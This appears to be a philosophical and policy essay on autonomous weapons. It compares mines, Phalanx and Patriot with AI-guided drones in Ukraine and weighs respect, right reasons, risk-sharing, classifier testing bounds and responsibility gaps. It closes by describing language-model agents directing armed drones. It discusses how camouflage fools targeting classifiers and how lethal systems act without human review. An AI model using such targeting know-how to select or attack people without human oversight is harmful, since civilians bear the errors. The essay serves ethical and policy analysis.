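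They describe Aegis and Patriot as autonomous systems under human supervision. In their view, these differ substantively from fully autonomous weapons only in that a human carefully watches them and can override them. The precedent is therefore close but hard to use. If the supervision is careful, Patriot is not an example of a machine selecting targets by itself. If the supervision is nominal, the comparison holds, but Patriot's poor record in 2003 weakens the case for letting machines do so.

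The fact that existing law covers a weapon also doesn't show that the law is enough. The 1996 protocol covered anti-personnel mines in detail, and many governments still decided that a ban was necessary. Schmitt and Thurnher might not be persuaded by this example, since they mention the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as cases where the debate went wrong, at least in the US government's view.

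### Whether older weapons count as autonomous

Some people reject the first premise by defining autonomous weapons more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard call a mine automatic rather than autonomous. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, counts only weapons complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack, which excludes Phalanx. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and Schmitt and Thurnher, who opposed its call for a ban, agreed that none had gone beyond the design stage.

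Crootof argued in 2015 that both sides were wrong. She asked why people call a weapon that identifies, tracks and engages an incoming threat "automated" but object to future "autonomous" weapons that would do the same. Her definition covers any weapon that can independently select and engage targets "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". By this definition, several countries already had autonomous weapons, such as Israeli and British missiles and Chinese and Russian sea mines that release torpedoes.

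She drew two lessons from this. One is that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, because armed forces already use some of them lawfully. This is valid, but a lawful example refutes only the claim that all such weapons are unlawful. It does not show whether the ones that hunt people are lawful. Part of her evidence of lawful use is also that hardly anyone has criticized these weapons, and Bode and Watts see that lack of criticism as how a nominal human role became normal.

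Her other lesson is that states will not give up weapons that work. She lists eight things that help a ban succeed, including a weapon's cruelty or ineffectiveness and a narrowly drafted ban. She finds that only one of them, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, are more hopeful. They think killer robots still lie in the future, and that people find it easier to forgo a gain than to give up something they already rely on. They also cite the Ottawa Treaty as proof that countries can agree to renounce a weapon. But the treaty fits neither account very well, because many armies gave up mines after relying on them for decades.

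Nobody decides who will step on a mine, whether or not the mine is called automatic. Anyone who thinks the lack of such a decision is wrong in itself has to say whether it is also wrong in the case of mines.

### Sparrow's argument from respect

The philosopher Sparrow looks for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if they never hit the wrong target. He grants that they could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones in some settings, such as fights between submarines or between aircraft, so he rejects the claim that they are inherently indiscriminate. He doubts the reply that robots need only do better than human soldiers, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that other soldiers usually kill three.

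The fault Sparrow proposes comes from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject" and should express an attitude to that person, not just to the situation. This does not rule out killing. A soldier who asks whether the figure ahead is a combatant accepts that the person may not be one and would then have a right not to be attacked. For Sparrow, asking this question is a way of acknowledging the other person's humanity, and a soldier who shoots at anything that moves never asks it.

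The most developed form of the objection from human dignity is that when a machine picks the target, no human seems to have considered whether this particular person should live or die. That missing intention looks deeply disrespectful even when the victim is a lawful target.

Sparrow then tests the idea against older weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is inside, but the people are there, and someone could in principle find out their names. A mine's victims can be even more anonymous, because when a soldier lays it there may be no fact yet about whom it will kill. If a soldier can use these weapons and still respect the enemy as Nagel requires, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Anonymity therefore cannot be the decisive fault.

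The remaining complaint depends on who does the killing. If the robot does, the relation that Nagel requires is missing, because the robot is not a person and cannot respect anyone. But Sparrow finds it hard to say that a machine kills people in this sense unless it is a real moral agent. If the robot is only the means by which an officer kills, the officer has a relation to the victims, and the complaint has to be that this means of killing expresses contempt for them. Whether it does depends on convention, meaning what people in a society commonly take an act to express.

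He suspects some machines could fall in between, with enough agency to break the link between the officer's intention and the death, and so create a responsibility gap. But he thinks at least some of the weapons now in development will have no agency, and for those the moral question depends entirely on convention.

### What convention can support

Conventions about respect can matter morally. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies differ on what counts as mutilation. Sparrow cites a 2013 survey that found high levels of public hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes the respondents to mean that such killing treats human beings like vermin. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that a missile does the same thing to its victim whether it comes from a robot or a piloted helicopter. Sparrow answers that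 the officer who sends out a robot is using the robot, and not only the missile, as a means of killing, so people can object to the robot even if they accept the missile.

If he is right, the third premise of the argument from precedent could be false even though mines and AI weapons work in relevantly similar ways. Burying a body at sea honours the dead and dumping it overboard insults them, though the two acts are physically much the same. Similarly, people who tolerate mines but recoil from AI weapons need not be inconsistent.

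Conventions change, and Sparrow concedes in a note that if robots become a familiar part of war, public revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. But a wrong that disappears once people get used to it is hard to see as evil in itself. Sparrow replies that people recognized chemical weapons as evil only after a long argument. That is true, but gas choked soldiers just as badly before public opinion turned against it. If the robot is merely a tool, and an accurate one, it causes no comparable injury for people to recognize later.

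The evidence for the convention is also weak. A survey taken before most people had seen such weapons may have measured their feelings about how films portray them. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, since people recoil from harmless things and accept harmful ones.

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered Sparrow in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), which dismisses the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons as illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins retrace the exchange that followed in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Jenkins and Purves had argued that a robot that killed fewer civilians might show more respect than ordinary weapons do. Sparrow objected that sparing bystanders does not determine how a weapon treats the people it kills. Skerker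 and colleagues accept that objection but reject his claim that robots belong with poison gas and napalm, because people condemn those weapons for their cruelty and a robot need not be cruel.

Sparrow also discusses mines in his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016). He uses the example of a fenced minefield to argue that a weapon is not evil in itself just because armies usually use it indiscriminately. Calling a weapon evil in itself therefore requires some other basis, and he proposes respect.

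### Acting for the right reasons

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard summarizes two objections to autonomous weapons from Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser. They hold that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. The second objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

Suppose two soldiers shoot an enemy storming their post. One fires to defend the post, and the other to find out what killing feels like. Both shots are lawful and have the same result, but most people would think worse of the second soldier. Christian writers on just war have cared about soldiers' motives since Augustine. Acting for a reason plausibly requires beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness. If a robot has none of these, it shoots the same attacker for no reason.

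Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had developed the objection that robots cannot act for good reasons, now concede that it "cuts both ways", because robots cannot act out of hatred either. If soldiers often kill from bad motives, caring about motives would be a reason to replace those soldiers with robots.

A mine has no reasons either, but it doesn't choose its victims, so the objection seems to apply only to devices that do. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while one with a camera could recognize children and spare them. On this view, the mine with the camera has a fault the ordinary mine lacks, because it selects soldiers without the right reasons. This is odd but not absurd, because the objection is meant as one reason against a weapon that other reasons can outweigh. Here the children's lives would surely outweigh it. But if the fault is so easy to outweigh, it cannot put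 a weapon in a moral category of its own.

Skerker and colleagues try to repair the objection. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may attack each other so long as they follow the rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. By taking on their role, soldiers in effect give up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers.
2. A person can give up a right of this kind only to someone who can bear duties, and that takes a grasp of what a human life is worth.
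3. A machine has no life of its own to value, so it cannot grasp this.
4. An officer's permission to attack does not include a permission to hand the task to something that could never hold that permission itself.

They compare the officer to an accountant who may look at a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. On this view, a robot wrongs every soldier it kills, however accurately it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. They offer this mainly to explain why so many people find the weapons grotesque. One of the three admits to minding death by robot no more than death by terrorist.

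They think long-range weapons escape the objection because an officer who fires a missile still does the targeting. They also grant that unsophisticated autonomous weapons are only a means of killing, so presumably mines and Phalanx escape it as well. Only a machine good enough to follow the laws of war would count as taking over the task, and it is not obvious why that ability should make the difference. An accountant who checks the client's papers with software has not shown them to another firm, and better software would not change that. The comparison works only if the machine is already something like an agent, which is the point in dispute.

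### Agent or tool

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, makes this point against both Sparrow and the argument from right reasons. He thinks it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the weapon is not an agent, he argues, the people who built and used it are responsible for whatever they knew or should have known it would do. A harm that no one could have foreseen is an accident, like any other malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for its own actions, and it may also have rights, so switching it off or sending it to fight could wrong it.

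He believes such weapons are not agents. He compares them to institutions and says it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise treats the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. If so, the reasons that matter are those of the people involved, which can be good or bad, as with any weapon.

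Robillard says Susanne Burri's chapter *In Defense of Killer Robots* takes a similar view. Skerker and colleagues cite Burri for the practical worry that armed groups could easily get small, cheap autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, since one can find nothing wrong in principle with a weapon and still not want it to spread.

Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have a moral relationship with the enemies who use weapons against them, not with the weapons' designers. Otherwise, they say, a retired engineer could become a legitimate target for having helped design an aircraft 30 years earlier. But Robillard also holds users responsible, and a designer can share responsibility for a death without becoming a legitimate target.

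A better reply is that agency comes in degrees. Children and dogs make choices without being fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller accept this but deny that it helps the critics much. A commander who gives rifles to children is responsible for the people the children kill, because the commander knew they lacked the judgement to use them. On this view, a partly autonomous robot would not relieve its users of blame either.

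### Sharing out the risk

Simpson and Müller think the question should be how a weapon redistributes risk. They accept that reducing total deaths is not enough, and explain why with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each face a small risk of death, and compares two ways of reducing that risk. Simpson and Müller added the last row of the table.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
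|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of others. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer, though some gain more. Simpson and Müller think that a country sending robots to war could resemble the unequal reduction, because its own soldiers would no longer face any risk and the enemy's civilians might face less than before.

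Let *r*₁ be the risk that a human army wrongly kills a given enemy civilian, and *r*₂ the same risk from an army with robots. The robots are permissible only if

*r*₂ < *r*₁

and only if *r*₂ is also as low as the technology allows. Some robots may still kill civilians by mistake. Simpson and Müller compare this to a dam that protects a valley from floods. It brings a new danger, since it might burst, but the villagers are better off if that is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

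This test gives results for older weapons that are close to the ones governments reached, and applying it doesn't require knowing whether a human selected the target. Phalanx adds almost no risk to civilians on the open sea, while a mine that stays live for decades adds a great deal. A mine with a reliable timer adds less, but it would still fail the test if the army could defend the same ground another way with less danger to civilians.

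The test has two limits. First, Simpson and Müller assume that the war would happen anyway. Sparrow suspects that robots will make war more likely because fewer of a country's own soldiers will die, in which case civilians should compare a war fought with robots to peace. He admits that remotely piloted drones raise the same problem. Second, Simpson and Müller assume that soldiers have no complaint if a robot kills them. They are answering Sparrow's earlier argument about responsibility, and their reply does not address his argument from respect, which is a complaint on behalf of the soldiers.

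### Running the argument backwards

If an AI weapon is no worse than a mine or a cruise missile, all three may be acceptable or all three may be objectionable. Sparrow acknowledges that the comparison may make people more uneasy about the familiar weapons. He says only that rejecting robots while tolerating those weapons might seem unfair.

Leveringhaus considers a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions. Which of the enemy soldiers dies is largely a matter of chance. Leveringhaus sees no moral difference when an officer orders a machine to attack enemy combatants and it hits one rather than another. In both cases a human chose the kind of target, and the victim happened to be where the weapon struck. He doesn't think a machine's inability to appreciate the value of life makes a difference either, since the NATO pilots who bombed Kosovo from 15,000 feet probably weren't thinking much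 about the value of life. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

The strength of the reversed argument depends on the weapon. It doesn't apply to Phalanx when the gun shoots down a missile, because there is nobody on board who could be wronged. Applied to mortars and bombers, it would imply that most of modern warfare is wrong. A pacifist will accept that conclusion, but most people are more confident that soldiers are sometimes justified in firing mortars than they are in any theory about what respect requires.

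Anti-personnel mines are the hardest case for people who rely on precedent. The older weapons that governments have accepted, such as Phalanx, Harpy and Captor, select objects as targets, not people. The best-known older weapon that attacks people without anyone selecting them is the anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned, mainly because it harms civilians. That reason would not apply to a machine that could spare civilians, but anyone who wants to build a machine that hunts people still has no accepted precedent for it.

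In offering a choice between all and none, Leveringhaus also overlooks a difference between the mortar and the mine. The mortar's crew has some reason to believe that enemy soldiers are in that position now, and the shell lands within about a minute. A soldier who lays a long-lived mine has no such belief about its eventual victims. One could reasonably hold that respect requires someone to judge, close to the time of the attack, that the people in danger are combatants. The mortar would meet this standard, but the long-lived mine would not. An autonomous weapon might meet it if sent for five minutes into a trench that scouts have just seen full of enemy soldiers, but not if left to roam a city for a week. On this view, it is wrong to delegate target selection to a machine without tight limits, but machine selection is not wrong in itself.

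Even for a robot entering a trench, a mortar may be the wrong comparison. The law does not require a mortar shell to be able to recognize surrender, but infantry who enter the trench must accept a surrender and spare the wounded. If a robot replaces those soldiers, the people inside lose that protection unless the robot can provide it, and the precedent of shells and missiles does not make up for the loss.

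## Learned behaviour, predictability and responsibility

The argument from precedent relies on weapons whose triggers somebody designed. One engineer decided how hard a foot must press to set off a mine, and another decided how fast an object must approach a ship before Phalanx fires at it. Some newer weapons have a target profile derived from training data rather than written by an engineer. Someone who accepts that letting a machine select targets isn't wrong in itself could still see a moral difference, because the people who launch such a weapon may not know what it will attack.

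### Written rules and trained classifiers

Suppose a ship's gun fires at any object approaching faster than 500 miles per hour. Anyone who reads this rule can tell that the gun should fire at an object approaching at 510 but not at one approaching at 490. The radar may measure the speed wrongly, but testers know the threshold and can try objects on either side of it.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into categories. Engineers who want one that recognizes tanks don't have to describe a tank. Training works roughly like this:

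1. People collect thousands of images and label the ones that show tanks.
2. The program turns each image into numbers and combines them with adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are no better than guesses.
3. A training procedure compares the scores with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.
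4. After many repetitions, most tanks score high and most other things score low. Engineers then choose a threshold, say 0.9, above which the weapon treats an object as a tank.

The criteria are now in the classifier's weights, of which there may be millions. Engineers can print out every weight but can't usually point to one that stands for a turret or a gun barrel. Training also favours any pattern that separates the labelled images, whether or not it has much to do with tanks. If most of the tanks stood in mud and most of the other vehicles on tarmac, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize mud. It would still do well on more images from the same collection.

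Engineers keep some control because they choose the categories, the images and the threshold. A higher threshold makes the weapon miss more tanks and attack fewer tractors. But as long as some tractors score higher than some tanks, no threshold will prevent both mistakes.

In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz described a loitering munition that checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank, and he called its algorithm deterministic. With fixed weights, a classifier should always give the same image the same score. But a weapon in flight hardly ever meets an image that somebody has already tested. Kramer (2026) notes in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that learned rules let a system handle situations nobody anticipated, and that no one can therefore fully predict what it might do.

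### When the field differs from the training data

In 2026, Russian crews started painting zebra stripes on their trucks to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the drones' classifier was trained on. A person would still see an oddly painted truck. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. Russia can then change the stripes.

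A drone that fails to recognise a striped truck misses a lawful target, but the same weakness could endanger civilians. If unfamiliar paint can lower a truck's score, an unfamiliar civilian object could get a high one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A similar error could cause a drone to hit a civilian vehicle, such as a bus.

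These mistakes matter most when nobody checks them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of the same opaque recognition software. If the software only labels objects for a person, that person can catch a wrong label before anyone fires. If it is part of an autonomous weapon, the same label can lead to an attack without human review, and no one can stop the attack if the weapon is out of radio range.

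### What drones in Ukraine select

The drones in Ukraine are the best-documented case of weapons whose behaviour is learned but narrow. Their classifiers recognize a few categories of object and can't do much else. In the most common use, a human pilot picks the target and the software keeps the drone locked on to it for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous.

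*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025, reports that drones that could steer themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. They could lock on from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. These gains are impressive, but Ukrainian forces were content with hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The percentages also measure only how accurately the drones steered, so a strike on the wrong truck would still count as a success.

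The same report describes ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap that fits most strike drones. Its software learned from publicly available images and distinguishes tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. A category for civilian cars could help a drone avoid them if the software labels the car correctly and the car really is civilian.

By June 2026 the software was doing more. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that operators fly drones to a chosen map square, where the onboard computer takes over, looks for military equipment and steers the drone into it. The ministry says the software also rejects decoys by comparing shape, surface texture and heat. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind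 The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the Azov corps says his side sends drones along sections of road in "hunting mode" with a list of priority vehicles. He says the software can recognize and attack a vehicle by itself, but his unit's policy is that an operator always decides.

A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these American-made drones in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This does not establish how many strikes a person approved. If the officer's policy is typical, most of these drones were semi-autonomous in use, and a new policy could make them autonomous without any change to their trained weights.

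In 2026 CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, although Russia had come closest. Some drones have nevertheless selected their final target without a human. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that near the end of its flight it selected its exact target, probably a propane tank.

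The evidence that the drone was autonomous is strong but indirect. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it flew in a group of about six drones, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars inside them. One was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the names of the categories of object its software would attack, but these would not have told them which tanks, barrels or water heaters the software would classify as propane tanks.

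The drone's classifier may not have made a mistake. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and never reached its target. The worst decision was apparently made by the people who sent it to a petrol station in a city.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts an earlier case that involved hardly any selection. A Ukrainian manufacturer has said that in a one-off test near Bakhmut, two years before that account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met. They killed two Russian soldiers. Whatever else was wrong with those instructions, the drones' users knew what the drones would attack.

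### Unknown victims and unknown reactions

A mine is also unpredictable, but in a different way. The number of wrong attacks to expect from a weapon is roughly

expected wrong attacks = *N* × *p*

where *N* is the number of people or objects it must not attack that come within its reach, and *p* is the chance that it attacks any one of them. Someone who lays a pressure mine knows *p* quite well, since it is close to 1 for any adult who treads on the plate. *N* is the unknown, and it can go on growing for decades. With a learned system, *p* is uncertain too, and it may change with the light, the season or a coat of paint.

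| Weapon | What its users know about its reaction | What they know about who or what it will meet |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | It explodes under enough weight | Less each year |
| Phalanx (automatic mode) | It fires at objects that move in a certain way | A good deal in mid-ocean, less in a busy strait |
| Drone with a trained classifier | Only what tests suggest | Depends on the area and the time allowed |

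A weapon whose reaction is uncertain can be safer than one whose reaction is known. A civilian would much rather encounter a drone whose chance of attacking them is uncertain but below 0.01 than a mine that is almost certain to explode. Predictability is valuable mainly because it lets the user prevent harm, and a mine's user can do that only by keeping people away from it.

The same is true of the drone. If *p* is 0.002, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1 for a drone that encounters 500 civilian vehicles and 0.01 for a drone that encounters five. Tight limits on area and time therefore help even when nobody knows *p* precisely. They help less if the classifier has an unsuspected flaw, such as giving every ambulance a high score, and the drone goes where the ambulances are.

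### Sparrow's uncertainty criterion

Sparrow counts a weapon as autonomous only if, even when it works perfectly, there is "some uncertainty about which objects and/or persons it will attack and why". This excludes Phalanx. His model case is a weapon whose behaviour depends on machine learning. He suggests that people will find themselves talking about "its" reasons to make sense of what such a weapon does.

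Phalanx and learned systems both leave people uncertain about which objects they will attack, so this uncertainty does not distinguish them. No one aboard the USS Jarrett predicted that its Phalanx gun, working as designed, would fire at chaff and hit the USS Missouri. Nobody knows whom a working mine will kill either.

Errors are harder to explain when a system's behaviour is learned than when it follows written rules. After the Missouri incident, an engineer could say that the chaff had met the gun's written criteria, and could change those criteria. After a classifier gives a bus a high score, engineers may have several theories and no way to be sure which is right. They can retrain it with more pictures of buses, but only further tests will show whether that has fixed the error or shifted it to another vehicle.

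It is also hard to say when a learned system is "working perfectly". A gun that fires at an object its rule excludes is broken, but when a classifier mistakes a bus for a tank, every part may be working as it did in training, and the mistake may be one of the small share of errors that everybody expected. The line between malfunction and normal operation is therefore much less clear, which matters for deciding who is to blame.

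The criterion still distinguishes weapons only by degree. Sparrow includes complex robots that don't use machine learning, and Patriot's written rules were elaborate enough to surprise its own crews, while some trained classifiers are simple enough to predict fairly well in the setting they were trained for. Soldiers are unpredictable too, although a court can ask them for their reasons. The criterion identifies a real problem of knowledge, which affects how far people may rely on a weapon, but it does not show that the weapon has become an agent.

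### What testing can establish

When nobody can read off the criteria, people have to learn the error rate by trying the system many times. Suppose testers show a drone's software 3,000 things it should leave alone, each trial is independent of the others, and it never attacks. The true chance of a wrong attack, *p*, might still be above zero. The chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance at 5 percent:

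(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. If it were higher, they would probably have seen at least one wrong attack. A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials, provided none included a wrong attack.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong attacks it allows for in 10,000 decisions |
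|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column is an average at the highest error rate consistent with the tests, and the real number may be zero. A record of 3,000 trials without a mistake is compatible with ten wrong attacks in 10,000 decisions, even though it sounds like near-certainty. A single wrong attack in the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.16 percent.

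If 10,000 drones hunted without human approval, and each came across ten civilian vehicles before it found a target, there would be 100,000 decisions about whether to attack a civilian vehicle. A 0.1 percent bound on the error rate would then allow up to 100 wrong attacks.

The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 images are frames from 30 short videos, and the software tends to get either all of a video right or all of it wrong, the testers have only about 30 independent trials. The bound is then close to 10 percent.

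Most important, the result holds only if conditions in the field resemble those in the tests. Zebra paint is used to make them differ, and snow or smoke can do so by accident. Retraining also changes the weights, so strictly speaking the old trials describe a system that no longer exists. The Azov officer told Altman that in his war everything from navigation to control systems can change in three months, and that units modify the drones themselves. An army in that position may never finish a test before the results are out of date.

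A test should also cover more than recognition. Sparrow mentions decommissioned tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. Labelling such a tank correctly would count as a success in an image test, but a drone that acted on the label would attack the playground. He also points out that a warship too badly damaged to fight may look the same on radar as one still dangerous.

Horowitz is fairly relaxed about testing because he thinks nobody wants weapons to work more than the armed forces do. This argument is convincing when the risk is that a weapon will miss or attack its own side. Armies have less reason to find out how often a drone kills the other side's civilians, and an army that targets petrol stations has very little reason to.

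Sparrow's deeper objection is that a "merely statistical" ability to tell civilians from soldiers may fall short of what people owe to civilians. But every way of fighting has an error rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, since an ordinary shell can't tell civilians from soldiers at all. Sparrow's objection is stronger when an AI weapon replaces a soldier who could have walked up and checked than when it replaces a shell.

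### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by machines that learn. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. Training, and not the designer, settles how a learned system behaves, so its makers cannot foresee or control what it does.
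3. The officer who activates the system cannot foresee or control it either.
4. The system itself cannot bear blame or suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.
6. A war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
7. So armies should not use such weapons.

In Matthias's account, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes it, control passes gradually from the designer to the system's own training. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought this left society to choose between banning the machine and accepting that no one answers for what it does. Sparrow added that someone must answer for deaths in war, which makes the difficulty of assigning blame an argument against the weapon.

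Under a working rule for ordinary machines, the operator is responsible when the machine works as specified, and the maker may be responsible when it doesn't. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) traces this rule partly to Matthias. For example, a driver is responsible for steering into a wall, and the manufacturer is responsible for brakes that fail. The rule depends on a specification, but a classifier doesn't come with one that identifies which pictures it will get wrong.

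Philosophers disagree about how serious this gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that his argument about responsibility was controversial and probably depended on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have.

### Answering for a known risk

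The premise about foresight is too strong, because people are often responsible for harms they could not have predicted in detail. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where families are picnicking doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but he knows that he is putting them in danger and is responsible for doing so.

An officer who activates a tested system can better judge the danger. If the tests can't rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent and the drones will encounter 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistaken attack could be as high as 63 percent. The officer can't predict which vehicle might be hit, but can hardly call a resulting death unforeseeable, and is responsible for deciding that the attack was worth the risk. Horowitz similarly holds that a trained human who activates the weapon is accountable for it just as an archer is for an arrow.

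The premise about makers is also too strong for narrow systems. Engineers choose the training pictures, and if they left out ambulances, they are responsible for the omission. They can freeze the weights before launch, so the system in flight is the one they tested. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be a harder case, because its error rate could change after the tests.

A measured error rate could serve as the missing specification. Suppose the makers certify fewer than one wrong attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles, by day and in summer. If the drones do worse in those conditions, the makers or the testers have to explain why. If an officer sends them out at night in snow, the officer takes on the extra risk of using them in untested conditions. If nobody has measured the rate, launching the drones is reckless, except perhaps in an emergency that leaves no better way to defend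 people. There is no responsibility gap in any of these cases.

Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, because the tests were honest, the risk was low and the attack was justified. Ordinary bombing also causes such deaths. Müller, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that people do not generally assume that someone is responsible for every event. Somebody should still have to investigate, compensate the family and withdraw the weapon if it proves worse than promised. These duties also help beforehand, since builders who expect to answer for their choices tend to make them more carefully.

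A more practical worry is that people will blame whoever is easiest to reach, as may have happened to the Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand. An officer who receives a drone with a false test report would be in much the same position. Holding that officer responsible for the whole risk would be unfair, and those who wrote or approved the report should bear more of the responsibility.

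### Did anyone answer for mines?

If people must answer for the risks they knowingly impose, soldiers who lay mines should bear a great deal of responsibility, because they know that a mine will go off under anyone. On paper, the law holds some of them accountable. The 1996 protocol requires states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules, and the Ottawa Treaty requires its members to penalize the use of anti-personnel mines.

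It is hard to find a case in which a court punished a soldier because a civilian stepped on a mine years after he had laid it. By then the soldier may be dead and the records lost, and the mine may have been lawful when he laid it. Wilful killing is also difficult to prove against someone who never knew the victim existed. Governments mostly turned the responsibility into shared duties to fence, record, warn and clear, so the people who had to deal with a carelessly laid minefield were often not the ones who had laid it.

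Mines therefore left something close to a responsibility gap, although everyone understood how they worked. The gap arose because records were poor and time passed between laying a mine and the death it caused. Defenders of AI weapons are right in principle that a human will always be accountable, as with any earlier weapon, but the experience with mines suggests that this accountability may fail in practice.

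Drones could leave better evidence, since a computer can store the launch order, the software version and the last camera images. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned more from one minicomputer than anyone could from a pressure plate, but they could read it only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its drone software so that the enemy can't copy it. The same encryption would keep out an investigator on the other side trying to learn why a drone had killed someone.

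## General-purpose AI: judgment, interpretation of orders and refusal

The classifiers in Ukraine's drones sort images into a few categories that people chose before launch. A large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, can instead attempt many kinds of task that a user describes in ordinary language. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a map, a camera feed and the controls of a drone.

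*AerialClaw* (2026) describes an open-source framework for drones in which the agent works in a loop:

1. The model receives the mission in words, a list of skills the drone can perform, a summary of what the sensors detect and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It outputs the next skill to use, with the details that skill needs.
3. A separate program checks the instruction and carries it out.
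4. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

Nobody fixes the sequence of steps in advance. Iannoli and Sciullo (2026) ran a swarm of drones in a similar way in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, and concluded that a language model needs a good deal of supporting software before its plans produce dependable behaviour.

Neither project involved weapons, but at least one company has shown an armed version. Scout AI (2026) announced a demonstration in California in which its Fury model turned a commander's plain-language objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot reported that, with no human intervening in real time, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, one of which attacked a truck used as a test target.

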